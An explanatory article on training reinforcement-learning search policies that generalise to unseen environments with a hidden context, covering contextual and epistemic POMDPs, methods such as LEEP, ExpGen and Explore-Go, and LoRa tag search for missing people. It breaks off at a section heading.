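# Generalising a learned search policy to unseen environments when the context is hidden

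## Search problems with a hidden context

A search policy is a rule for choosing where to look next, given the sensor readings so far. A drone might use one to find a lost hiker's radio tag, a wheeled robot to trace a gas leak by smell, or a household robot to find a mug in a kitchen it has never entered. Engineers often obtain these policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation, and shifts its behaviour towards those that have earned the most reward.

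A learned rule can fail when the searcher moves somewhere new, because the same sensor reading can mean something different there. A faint signal from a radio tag suggests that the tag is far away if the ground is open, but in a steep valley the tag may be close by, behind a ridge. Terrain, wind, lighting and floor plan all affect what a reading means, and the searcher usually has no instrument to measure them. Researchers call these background conditions the *context*. The problem of generalising under a hidden context is to train a policy that works, without retraining, in contexts it did not encounter in training.

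Search problems with a hidden context are usually modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees noisy observations of the state of the world, not the state itself. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought POMDP techniques from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998).

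### A beacon on the left or the right

A very small search problem can have all the parts of a POMDP. A beacon lies to the left or right of an agent, each with probability 0.5. The agent points a detector left, gets a strong or weak reading, and then walks left or right. It earns a reward of 1 if it walks to the beacon and 0 otherwise.

The *state* here is the side on which the beacon lies. The agent chooses among *actions* (take a reading, go left, go right) and receives an *observation*, strong or weak. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that action a turns state s into state s′. The beacon does not move, so the state never changes in this case. The *observation function* O(o | s, a) gives the chance of observation o in each state. For example, the chance of a strong reading might be 0.8 when the beacon is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right. The *reward* R(s,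 a) scores each action, and in longer problems a discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later rewards. A *policy* maps the agent's experience to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It may use only the latest observation. If it uses the whole history of observations and actions, it is a *memory policy*.

Since the state is out of sight, the agent needs a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. Bayes' rule updates it after action a and observation o:

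b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum updates the old belief b to account for whatever the action may have changed. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and N rescales the results so that they add to 1. In the beacon example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side. A strong reading gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for right, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A second strong reading raises the belief in "left" to 0.94 if its errors are independent of those in the first. The agent needs to remember only its belief, because the same behaviour is optimal from then on after any two histories that lead to the same belief.

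With one reading, the best policy is to go left if the reading is strong and right if it is weak. This policy finds the beacon 80% of the time.

### The same reading in two contexts

The place just described is context A. In context B the detector is reversed, perhaps because a nearby source saturates the receiver. A strong reading now has probability 0.2 if the beacon is on the left and 0.8 if it is not, so "go left if strong" succeeds only 20% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

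A *contextual POMDP* describes both places at once. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, a simulator for training programs that probe computer networks for weaknesses, set it out in a form that amounts to this tuple:

⟨S, U, Ω, C, p, T, O, R, ρ, γ⟩

S, U and Ω are the sets of states, actions and observations. C is the set of contexts, and p(c) is the probability of context c. The transitions T(s′ | s, a, c), observation function O(o | s′, a, c), rewards R(s, a, c) and distribution of starting states ρ(s | c) can all depend on the context. The context is drawn from p(c) at the start of each episode, stays fixed until the episode ends, and is hidden from the agent. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises the average Σ_c p(c) V(π, c), where V(π, c) is the expected reward of π in context c. *C-IDS* (Shi, Dorothy and Fu, 2026) describes the same idea more briefly as a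 finite set of POMDPs that share their states and actions. In the network simulator, a context is a computer network with its machines, connections and flaws. For the beacon, only the observation function depends on c.

A hidden context requires no new mathematics. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) defines the whole family of problems as one larger POMDP whose state is the pair (s, c), where s is the underlying state and c is the context. The only restriction is that transitions never change c. The agent's belief is then a distribution over these pairs, which it still updates with Bayes' rule.

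For the beacon there are four pairs of state and context. If A and B are equally likely, each pair starts at 0.25. After a strong reading, the belief is 0.4 for "left, A", 0.1 for "right, A", 0.1 for "left, B" and 0.4 for "right, B". The two entries for "left" add up to 0.5, the same as at the start. More readings do not help, because "left, A" and "right, B" assign the same probability to every possible sequence of readings, so the agent's beliefs in them stay equal. After a hundred readings, the agent can be almost certain that one of those two pairs is true and still find both equally likely. Turning the detector to the right does not help either, because the same symmetry applies. *When to ASK* (2026) gives the general condition that if two contexts can turn two different states into the same observation, an agent cannot always tell which context it is in.

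The readings are not worthless, though. They have tied the side to the context, so that an agent that later learns the context also learns, with 80% reliability, where the beacon is. Suppose there is a calibration signal that names the context correctly 90% of the time. A policy that trusts it, reading the detector normally after "A" and in reverse after "B", succeeds with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

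in either context. That is close to the 80% that an agent told the true context would reach.

Whether training produces this policy depends on the mix of training episodes. Let 95% of them take place in A. When the signal says "B", the probability that the context really is B is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

A is still about twice as likely as B, so the policy with the highest training score ignores the signal. It finds the beacon in 77% of training episodes, against 74% for the policy that trusts the signal. In B, however, it fails four times out of five, and its success rate is 54 points lower than that of the policy that trusts the signal. The learning algorithm is working as intended, because it was meant to maximise average performance in training. Trusting the signal gives the higher training score only when B supplies more than a tenth of the training episodes.

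A second, independent calibration signal changes the result even with the lopsided mix. Two signals that both indicate B raise its probability to 0.81, which makes reversing the detector the better choice. A memory policy has the advantage that it can combine observations from the episode when no single one is strong enough to overturn the prior. If training contains no B, however, Bayes' rule leaves its probability at zero after any number of signals.

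| Policy | Success in A | Success in B | Average, A and B equally likely | Average, 95% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Go left if strong | 80% | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| Trust one calibration signal | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reverse only after two "B" signals | 79% | 69% | 74% | 79% |
| Know the true context | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a starker toy example. Context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A policy based only on the state cannot reliably choose the right action, however long it is trained. If the agent sees its reward and can act again in the same episode, it can infer the context from one try. The beacon agent cannot do this because it gets no feedback until it has walked, when the search is already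 over.

### Older models of the same problem

The contextual POMDP builds on the contextual Markov decision process (MDP), in which only the context is hidden. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) considers a website that has no record of a visitor's age or gender but can track which pages the visitor opens. Each type of visitor has its own MDP, which is a POMDP whose state is fully observed. A contextual MDP is a set of these MDPs with the same states and actions, and the learner has to infer from behaviour which one it is facing.

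Hallak and colleagues knew they could fold the context into the state and treat the result as a POMDP, but they chose not to. They thought POMDPs too general to bring out what is special about a hidden quantity that never changes. They also did not want to assume a probability distribution over contexts, since in their set-up the environment may pick one in a "random, adversarial or any other fashion". The second objection is stronger, because every percentage in the last two columns of the table assumes a known mix of A and B, and a rescue team rarely knows how likely its next valley is to resemble the last.

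They also measured *regret*, which is how far the learner falls short of an agent that knows the context from the start. The learner incurs regret in each new episode until it identifies the context, so total regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the learner has excellent models of every context. For episodes too short to identify the context, they suggested optimising the worst case instead.

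Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, had reached a similar model from robotics. A robot that has swung several bats should not have to learn from scratch with a new one, since a few numbers such as length and weight determine how any bat moves. Their hidden-parameter MDP draws these numbers from a prior at the start of each task and holds them fixed, while the reward function is the same for every task. They described it as a POMDP with two simplifications: the hidden part never changes during a task, and nothing else is hidden. Only the first applies to a search with a hidden context, because an agent that knows it is in context A still has to find the beacon.

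How should an agent act while it is unsure which process it faces? The Bayes-adaptive approach treats that uncertainty as part of the state. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains the step, the agent starts with a prior over the unknown dynamics, updates it by Bayes' rule from the history, and plans in an enlarged problem whose dynamics are known. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the equation for the best achievable value from state s with belief b about the dynamics:

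V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over next states s′. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the transition probability averaged over the candidate models, weighted by the current belief in each, and b′ is the belief after the agent observes s′. An action can therefore be worth taking for its immediate reward or because it improves the agent's belief. According to *MATE* (2026), the best policy in a contextual MDP needs only the current state and the posterior over contexts. If the state is also hidden, the policy needs the belief over pairs (s, c) instead.

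*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the best exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future reward. In the beacon example, when A and B are equally likely, one calibration signal raises success from 50% to 74%, so the agent should give up as much as 0.24 of its reward of 1 to obtain it. When the probability of A is 95%, the same signal still carries information about the context, but it is worth nothing to the agent because no reading would change what the agent does.

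Solving the Bayes-adaptive equation exactly is feasible only for small problems, so practical methods approximate it. Merging context and state into one POMDP does not remove that difficulty. Shi and colleagues reward the agent separately for identifying the context because, they argue, general-purpose POMDP solvers often produce poor policies when they treat the context as just another hidden variable.

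### What different authors mean by "context"

The word "context" has no settled meaning. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, it covers whatever distinguishes one environment from another, even the random seed that generates a video game level, and the agent may or may not see it. The context can also be partly visible, as in *Generalisation to unseen topologies* (Engwegen, Brinks and Böhmer, 2024), which trained an agent to control simulated networks of nerve cells. The agent sees two parts of the context, the cell to control and the firing pattern to produce, but not the third, the wiring between the cells.

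In other work, the context can change during an episode. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) uses the term "contextual POMDP" for a hidden process that evolves over time. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of context: those drawn once per episode, those that jump at random between steps, and those whose jumps depend on the agent's actions. Biedenkapp proposes distinguishing *allogenic* contexts, which the environment imposes (gravity, terrain, lighting), from *autogenic* ones, which come from the agent itself, such as a battery running down. *Before We Adapt* (2026) divides context into a behavioural and a physical part, either of which may affect transitions, rewards or observations.

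The most confusing use of "context" is in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly makes single choices and the context is what it sees before each one. In an example from *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026), the context of a marketing decision is a customer's revenue and risk score, while the hidden condition of the economy, inflation or recession, is called the latent state. A reader used to search problems would call the economy the context and the customer's data the state.

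For a search inside one building or one valley, it is usually natural to use "context" in the narrow sense of a hidden condition that stays the same for the whole episode. Wind may not fit this definition because it can change direction partway through.

### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

To measure generalisation, Kirk and colleagues choose two subsets of C, one for training and one for testing. The learner may interact only with the training contexts, for a limited number of steps, and must then produce a policy. The policy's score is its expected reward over the test contexts. OpenAI's Procgen, a well-known benchmark, applies this method to video games. The policy trains on 200 generated levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels, which may include some it trained on. Engwegen and colleagues use a stricter design in which no test context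 occurs in training.

The test is *zero-shot*, meaning that the policy is not retrained in the test contexts and gets no data from them beforehand. The policy may still adjust within an episode, because the definition lets it use its whole history. An agent that reverses its reading of the detector after hearing the calibration signal has generalised zero-shot, provided that it learned to do this in training. Designers may also let the learner use facts in training that it will lack later, which researchers call *privileged information*. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a method for simulated racing cars and other tasks, the true context is available during training but withheld from the policy in the test.

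The *generalisation gap* is performance on the training contexts minus performance on the test contexts. A policy that trained only in A and goes left on a strong reading has a gap of 80 − 20 = 60 points when the test is B. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random also has a gap of about zero, so a small gap does not show that a policy performs well. In the table, tossing a coin and trusting the calibration signal both have a gap of exactly zero between A and B, although trusting the signal finds the beacon 1.5 times as often. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging a method first by its test performance and using the gap as a supplement. The gap is useful where an operator cares more about avoiding surprises than about a high average. Even then, it means little unless the rewards in the two sets are on the same scale.

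How far the test contexts are from the training contexts matters as much as how many there are. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while holding the other at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. If friction drops to 0.2, however, it is outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect a standard learned policy to do the right thing. The policy then needs another source of knowledge, such as a built-in assumption about how the contexts vary or a way to adapt during the episode.

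An agent trained on a limited set of environments is also unsure which environment it is in, even when it sees the state perfectly. This problem is called an *epistemic POMDP*.

### Shifts in what the agent sees and shifts in what its actions do

A *domain shift* is a difference between training and test environments, and it can be classified by which part of the tuple has changed. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, weather and time of day change the observation function, the road surface changes the transitions, a new city changes the starting states, and a new destination changes the reward.

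The first two kinds of shift require different corrections. If only the observation function changes, the right action in each *state* stays the same. With the beacon on the left, the agent should go left in both A and B. It has to correct how it infers the state from its reading, but it can keep the rest of its policy. If the transitions change, even an agent that sees the state perfectly may need a different plan, just as a car on ice has to brake earlier however clear the view. Some research covers only this second kind of shift. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction and keeps the rewards fixed.

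Benchmarks vary observations more often than dynamics. Of the 55 test environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 29 vary the observations and 19 the dynamics; ten vary only the observations, and one varies only the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues say this is because recolouring a simulated scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Good results on such benchmarks may therefore be stronger evidence of robustness to new appearances than to new physics.

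The boundary is mathematically less sharp than it looks. If we add the detector's polarity, normal or reversed, to the state of the beacon problem, A and B share a single observation function and differ only in their starting states. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that any finite set of POMDPs can be rewritten so that its members differ only in transitions and rewards, or only in observations and rewards, without changing which policies are best. To turn a difference in transitions into a difference in observations, they include a copy of the world for every environment in the state, run the copies in parallel, and let the environment determine which copy produces the agent's observations and rewards. This makes the state space much larger, so three environments with ten states each become one model with a thousand states.

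The distinction still matters in practice. Bovy and colleagues ran their solver on seven versions of a bird-conservation problem with a one-hour limit. It finished five when the environments differed in observations and rewards, and two when they differed in transitions and rewards.

### Five families of remedies

*Context inference* estimates the hidden context, or a useful summary of it, from the agent's own experience. *Domain randomisation* trains over many varied contexts so that the test context resembles some of them. *Domain adaptation* uses data from the target environment to align its observations, features or dynamics with those of training, so it is not strictly zero-shot. Another family of methods looks for features that predict the same thing in every context and builds the policy on those. *Worst-case planning* chooses the policy with the best performance in its worst context,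 rather than the best average across contexts.

These methods can lead to the same behaviour. If a designer randomises the beacon's training so that A and B come up equally often, the best policy trusts the calibration signal. A designer looking for a stable feature would find that neither the reading nor the signal alone is a reliable guide to the side, but that the combination "strong and 'A', or weak and 'B'" indicates left with 74% reliability in both contexts. Following that combination is the same policy as trusting the signal. The worst-case choice is also this policy, since no policy with one reading and one signal can guarantee more than 74% in both places. Domain adaptation would instead use a practice run in the new place. One reading with the beacon at a known position identifies the context correctly 80% of the time, so it serves as a slightly less reliable calibration signal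 that the agent has to collect itself.

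## Why doing well on the training environments is not enough

The beacon agent fails in context B because it can't tell from its observations which context it is in. An agent can have the same problem even when nothing is hidden. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure unambiguously. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so following the map always succeeds there, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to do that. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was worse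 in every training zoo.

By the usual definition this problem is fully observable, because the map gives the location. But the robot cannot learn to read every map from a limited number of zoos, and when it cannot read a map, the location is effectively hidden from it.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this idea as the *epistemic POMDP*, named for the uncertainty that comes from the agent's limited knowledge. They start with a prior P(M) over environments, where each M specifies the rules for every context, including those the agent has never entered. The training data D rule out some candidates and make others less likely, which leaves a posterior P(M | D). Two candidates can be identical on every training zoo but differ on the next one, so a perfect training score does not narrow the posterior to a single candidate.

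A test episode then works like one in a contextual POMDP. The hidden part is the environment M, drawn from this posterior, and the agent sees the state s in full. A policy π has the score

J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is its expected reward in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the true environment really is a draw from the prior, this score equals the policy's expected reward at test time. The policy with the highest score is therefore the best one for generalisation that anybody could choose from the same data. This is the Bayes-adaptive view applied to a single test episode, so exploring is worthwhile only if it pays off before that episode ends.

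The uncertainty about M comes from limited training data, so more training zoos would narrow the posterior over M. More training would not resolve the beacon agent's uncertainty about its context, because training can't reveal whether the detector it is holding today is reversed.

### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea by turning image classification into a game with repeated guesses. They used FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right or has made 20 guesses. It loses one point for each wrong guess. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and then tested it on new pictures.

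During training the picture determines the label, so the best policy names the right label on the first guess. DQN learned such a policy, which gives each picture one fixed label. When it misclassified a new picture, it kept giving the same wrong label, because its only input, the picture, had not changed.

Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN with two simple alternatives. One kept DQN's first guess and, if it was wrong, guessed at random after that. The other used a classifier trained on the same pictures and tried labels in order from most to least probable. All three agents did equally well in training, but both alternatives beat DQN on the test pictures.

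The difference can be large. For example, suppose the posterior for a new picture gives "shirt" a probability of 2/3 and "coat" and "pullover" 1/6 each.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt", up to 20 times | 6.7 |
| Random among the three every time | 2.0 |
| "Shirt" half the time, the others a quarter each | 1.7 |
| "Shirt" first, then random among the three | 1.0 |
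| "Shirt", then "coat", then "pullover" | 0.5 |

The agent that always says "shirt" is right on its first guess two times in three, which no strategy can beat. It still comes last because it loses 20 points for each failure. If the game allowed only one guess, as ordinary classification does, always saying "shirt" would be optimal. This is why Ghosh and colleagues argue that generalisation is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where it is always best to give the answer the model is most confident in.

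### What the theory proves

The best policy in an epistemic POMDP generally needs memory, because the episode so far is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy with memory in the guessing game is to try the answers from most to least probable, ruling out each one that fails.

A policy without memory generally does best by choosing at random with the right probabilities. For the guessing game without discounting, they show that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the *square root* of the label's posterior probability. The square roots of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, which gives the strategy in the middle row of the table. A policy that chooses the correct label with probability q makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average before choosing it. A policy that almost never tries the unlikely labels therefore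 makes many wrong guesses on average whenever one of them is correct.

They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every environment that fits the data and still do worse than acting at random. Imagine an action that earns 1 per step in 99% of the candidate environments and loses 199 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 99% of them, but the average reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1 per step. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between this action and doing nothing, which earns 0, loses half as much on average.

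The best action can even be suboptimal in every candidate environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. Action X earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, action Y does the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. Staying put is suboptimal in either environment, but X and Y each average −0.5, so the best memoryless policy stays put. An agent with memory could instead try X once and learn from the reward which action to take for the rest of the episode. In a long episode, it would gain far more from knowing this than the 0.5 it loses on average by trying X.

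Engineers often add randomness to a policy in the hope of making it more robust, for example by rewarding it for varying its actions in every state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail badly too. In their example, the agent descends a tree of left-or-right forks, with a prize at the far left or the far right, and returns to the top after each miss. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction, so it finds the prize on half of its descents. If there are ten forks and added randomness causes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the last nine, the success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. A policy with no randomness always ends up in the same place and never finds a prize at the other end, so the agent should act randomly, but only where it is uncertain.

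These proofs show that such posteriors can exist, but not how common they are. The link between a policy's score and its test performance also depends on the prior being correct.

### LEEP and its results on Procgen

Nobody can write down an exact posterior over video game levels, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP samples the training levels with replacement to create several overlapping sets (four in their experiments) and treats each set as one plausible environment. It trains a separate policy on each set with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalises each policy for diverging from a combined policy.

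LEEP forms the combined policy by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescaling the results to add to 1. Suppose three members choose left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while the fourth chooses left with 0.2 and right with 0.8. The maxima are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left 53% of the time, whereas averaging the four would give 73%. If all four members chose left with probability 0.9, the combined policy would go left 90% of the time, so one differing member is enough to make the choice nearly even.

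Ghosh and colleagues derive the penalty from a bound they prove. The combined policy earns at least the average reward of its members, minus a term that grows with their distance from it. Four specialist policies that behave incompatibly are therefore of little use. With a large enough penalty, the combined policy is optimal for the approximate posterior. But the theorem requires a penalty on the square root of the divergence between policies, with a weight that grows steeply as the agent looks further ahead. The guarantee therefore does not cover the algorithm they ran, which penalised the divergence itself with a weight of 1, found by a search on one game.

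With 200 training levels for each game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it on a fourth, BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

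In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) later ran LEEP and their own method, ExpGen, on all 16 games. The table gives average scores over ten runs after 25 million training steps. The maximum score is 10 in Maze and Heist, and scores are not comparable between games.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | LEEP, training | LEEP, test | ExpGen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
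| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

LEEP clearly helps on Maze and Heist, but on StarPilot and Miner it hardly learns to play, even on the training levels. Its generalisation gap on Miner is only 0.8, against 3.5 for PPO, but this is no advantage because LEEP does poorly on the training levels too. More training did not help on Miner, where its test score was still 0.8 after 50 million steps. On Dodgeball, the longer run put LEEP ahead of PPO, by 4.6 to 3.7.

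### Memory is not enough either

The best policy generally needs memory, but training an agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, may not produce a policy that works in new environments. Zisselman and colleagues trained a recurrent policy on 128 mazes with the walls and goal hidden, so that the agent saw only its own position. It reached the goal in 85% of training episodes but did no better than a random policy in new mazes. The agent had memorised the training mazes and had not learned how to search a maze in general. On the ordinary, fully visible Maze, adding memory to PPO changed the test score from 5.6 to 5.4.

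Once an agent has mastered its training mazes, a good general search method would not improve its results there, so training does not push it to learn one. ExpGen trains exploration separately. One policy, with memory, learns to visit as many different states as possible and ignore the goal. This skill carries over well. On Maze with 200 training levels, the policy's score dropped by only 1.7% on new levels, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. ExpGen also trains ten policies to seek the reward. During a test, it follows them when enough of them agree (six out of ten on Maze), and otherwise uses the exploring policy for a few steps.

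The agent's score depends heavily on what it does when it is unsure. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the Maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, slightly below LEEP's.

### Getting more out of a few training contexts

Hedging works around the agent's ignorance. Another approach is to learn more from the available contexts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The real episode starts from the state it reaches, and the main agent learns only from what happens after that.

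They explain the benefit with a cross-shaped grid in four versions, each with its own background colour and starting point. An agent that always takes the best route sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can learn a rule such as "blue means go down". This rule always works in training but is useless when the background is a new colour, such as white. If the agent also starts from other parts of the grid, it sees every colour with every correct move, so the false rule no longer works in training.

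Exploring more is not enough by itself. In a grid world of four connected rooms, with 200 training layouts, an agent that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the environment than Explore-Go but did worse on new layouts. It also estimated less accurately how good each state was. Weltevrede and colleagues think an agent needs both varied states and accurate estimates of their value.

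Explore-Go was also tested in a partially observable labyrinth in the video game environment ViZDoom, where the agent has a first-person view and must find a green vest. Two agents with recurrent networks were compared, one with Explore-Go and one without. The vest could be in any of four places in training and 14 in the test. The agents performed similarly in training, but the one with Explore-Go did significantly better in the test. This is a real search task, though a limited one, because the agent had to find an object in new places within a labyrinth it already knew.

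Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, try to generalise from a single context. The Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning rests, defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their *context-enhanced Bellman equation* has the same form, but for contexts the agent has not visited it uses a straight-line extrapolation from the training context c₀. If f(s, a, c) is the next state, the extrapolation is

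f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c) · (c − c₀)

and the method extrapolates the reward in the same way.

In Chapman and colleagues' simplest test problem, the next state is s + a + c, and the reward is the next state multiplied by c. In a one-dimensional version with training context c₀ = 0.5, s = 1 and a = 0.2, the agent moves to 1.7 and earns 0.85. For c = 0.6, the method shifts the next state to 1.8 and estimates a reward of 1.07, but the true reward is 1.08. For c = 0.7, it estimates 1.29, but the true reward is 1.33. Doubling the distance from the training context quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04. They prove a bound on the error in a fixed policy's value that also grows with the square of the distance.

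The method uses the formula to rewrite recorded steps as if they had happened in nearby contexts, then trains on the result. On a pendulum with varying gravity and target torque, this consistently beat training in the original context alone and roughly matched domain randomisation, which used real data from the neighbouring contexts. But when a simulated cheetah had to run at a speed above 2.6, well away from its training target, ordinary training did best.

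The method requires transitions and rewards to vary smoothly with the context, with continuous derivatives. The designer has to supply those derivatives for every recorded step, which is realistic if the equations of motion are known but much less so for a camera image of a kitchen. Moving a wall by half a metre can turn a corridor into a dead end, and a linear approximation cannot capture that change. The proof for deterministic dynamics also limits how far ahead the agent can look. The discount factor must be below 0.5 if a difference between two states never shrinks from one step to the next and the policy changes its action by as much as the state changes. A common choice is 0.99.

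For a search with a hidden context, the most serious requirement is that the agent must see the context. The beacon's detector might well meet the smoothness requirement, since the chance of a strong reading on the left can change gradually from 0.8 to 0.2. But the search is only a problem because the agent doesn't know that chance. Chapman and colleagues list partial observability as a question for future work.

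### When hedging is the right response

In the guessing game, the agent loses nothing by hedging through elimination, because it makes the same first guess as a confident agent and changes its mind only after learning that it was wrong. Hedging does hurt the zookeeper robot's performance in zoos whose maps it could have read, because peeking fails 5% of the time even there. Peeking is better than reading the map only while the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, and training on enough extra zoos would bring its error rate below that.

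Trial and error also requires feedback, another attempt, and mistakes that the searcher can recover from. Zisselman and colleagues warn that an agent should be careful about exploring during deployment when a wrong action can lead to disaster.

On Procgen, hedging largely makes up for a shortage of training levels. The picture in Maze shows every wall, so an agent that had learned to solve mazes from the picture would have no uncertainty to hedge against. On BigFish, much of the uncertainty that LEEP hedged against was avoidable. Colours there vary from level to level, and IDAAC, a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features, scored 18.5 on new levels in the comparison by Zisselman and colleagues, against 4.9 for LEEP and 6.0 for ExpGen.

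A drone that cannot sense the terrain would remain unsure what a faint signal means even after training in a thousand valleys. To tell whether uncertainty comes from hidden terrain or from too few training contexts, an engineer can add contexts and test a policy that does not hedge. If that policy catches up with the hedging policy, more data would be the better choice. If it levels off below the hedging policy, the agent's observations leave uncertainty that training cannot remove.

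An ensemble can also fail to detect the uncertainty. If every training context has a normal detector, all four members of a LEEP ensemble will learn to go left on a strong reading, because resampling the training contexts cannot add a new one. In context B, they will agree with each other and be wrong 80% of the time.

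## Finding a lost person's radio tag in an unfamiliar district

People with dementia sometimes wander from home and get lost. In Hong Kong, more than 3,000 families have attached Bluetooth tags to relatives at risk, and volunteers' phones pick up the signals. *Experiences of Deploying a Citywide Crowdsourcing Platform to Search for Missing People* (Fan, Li et al., 2024) reports that the system helped in 254 searches over four years. The median time from reporting someone missing to receiving the first signal was 59 minutes, because Bluetooth only works at short range.

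LoRa, short for "long range", is a radio protocol that reaches one to five kilometres. A LoRa tag can broadcast about once a minute for more than a year on one battery. When Fan and colleagues had testers carry LoRa tags along the routes that missing people had taken, the city's network of more than 300 fixed receivers picked up a signal within 50 seconds every time.

Most places have no such network, so somebody has to carry a receiver towards the tag, on foot or by drone. *LoRaCompass* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to direct that search in districts it has never encountered. Over a large enough area, the signal tends to get stronger towards the tag. The method relies on this pattern, which should hold when the context changes, and does not try to infer the hidden context.

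### The tag's position as the context

He and colleagues divide the district into a grid with points 100 metres apart, roughly the distance a person walks between two broadcasts. At each point the searcher waits for a signal and sends the reading and position to a server. The server replies with one of five actions: north, east, south, west or stop. If the searcher is at u and the tag is at c, the state is the displacement between them:

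s = u − c

The searcher knows u from GPS but does not know c, so the state is hidden. The observation is the signal strength v, which ranges from −120 to −30 dBm. This is a logarithmic scale on which 10 more decibels (dB) means ten times the power, so −90 dBm is stronger than −100. The reading is random, with a distribution that depends on both positions:

v ~ P(v | u, c)

Buildings, trees and hills between the two positions affect this distribution. If the tag moves to another street, the signal passes different obstacles, so readings taken 500 metres south of the tag follow a different distribution. He and colleagues therefore treat the tag's position as the context. In the beacon problem, the goal and the context were separate unknowns, but here c determines both.

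A move normally changes the state by one grid point, but the model allows for a searcher who sometimes ignores the instruction and moves at random. In training, a move earns +1 if it brings the searcher closer to the tag or keeps the searcher on it, and −1 otherwise. Calculating this reward requires the tag's true position, which is privileged information.

### Why signal histories mislead at a new site

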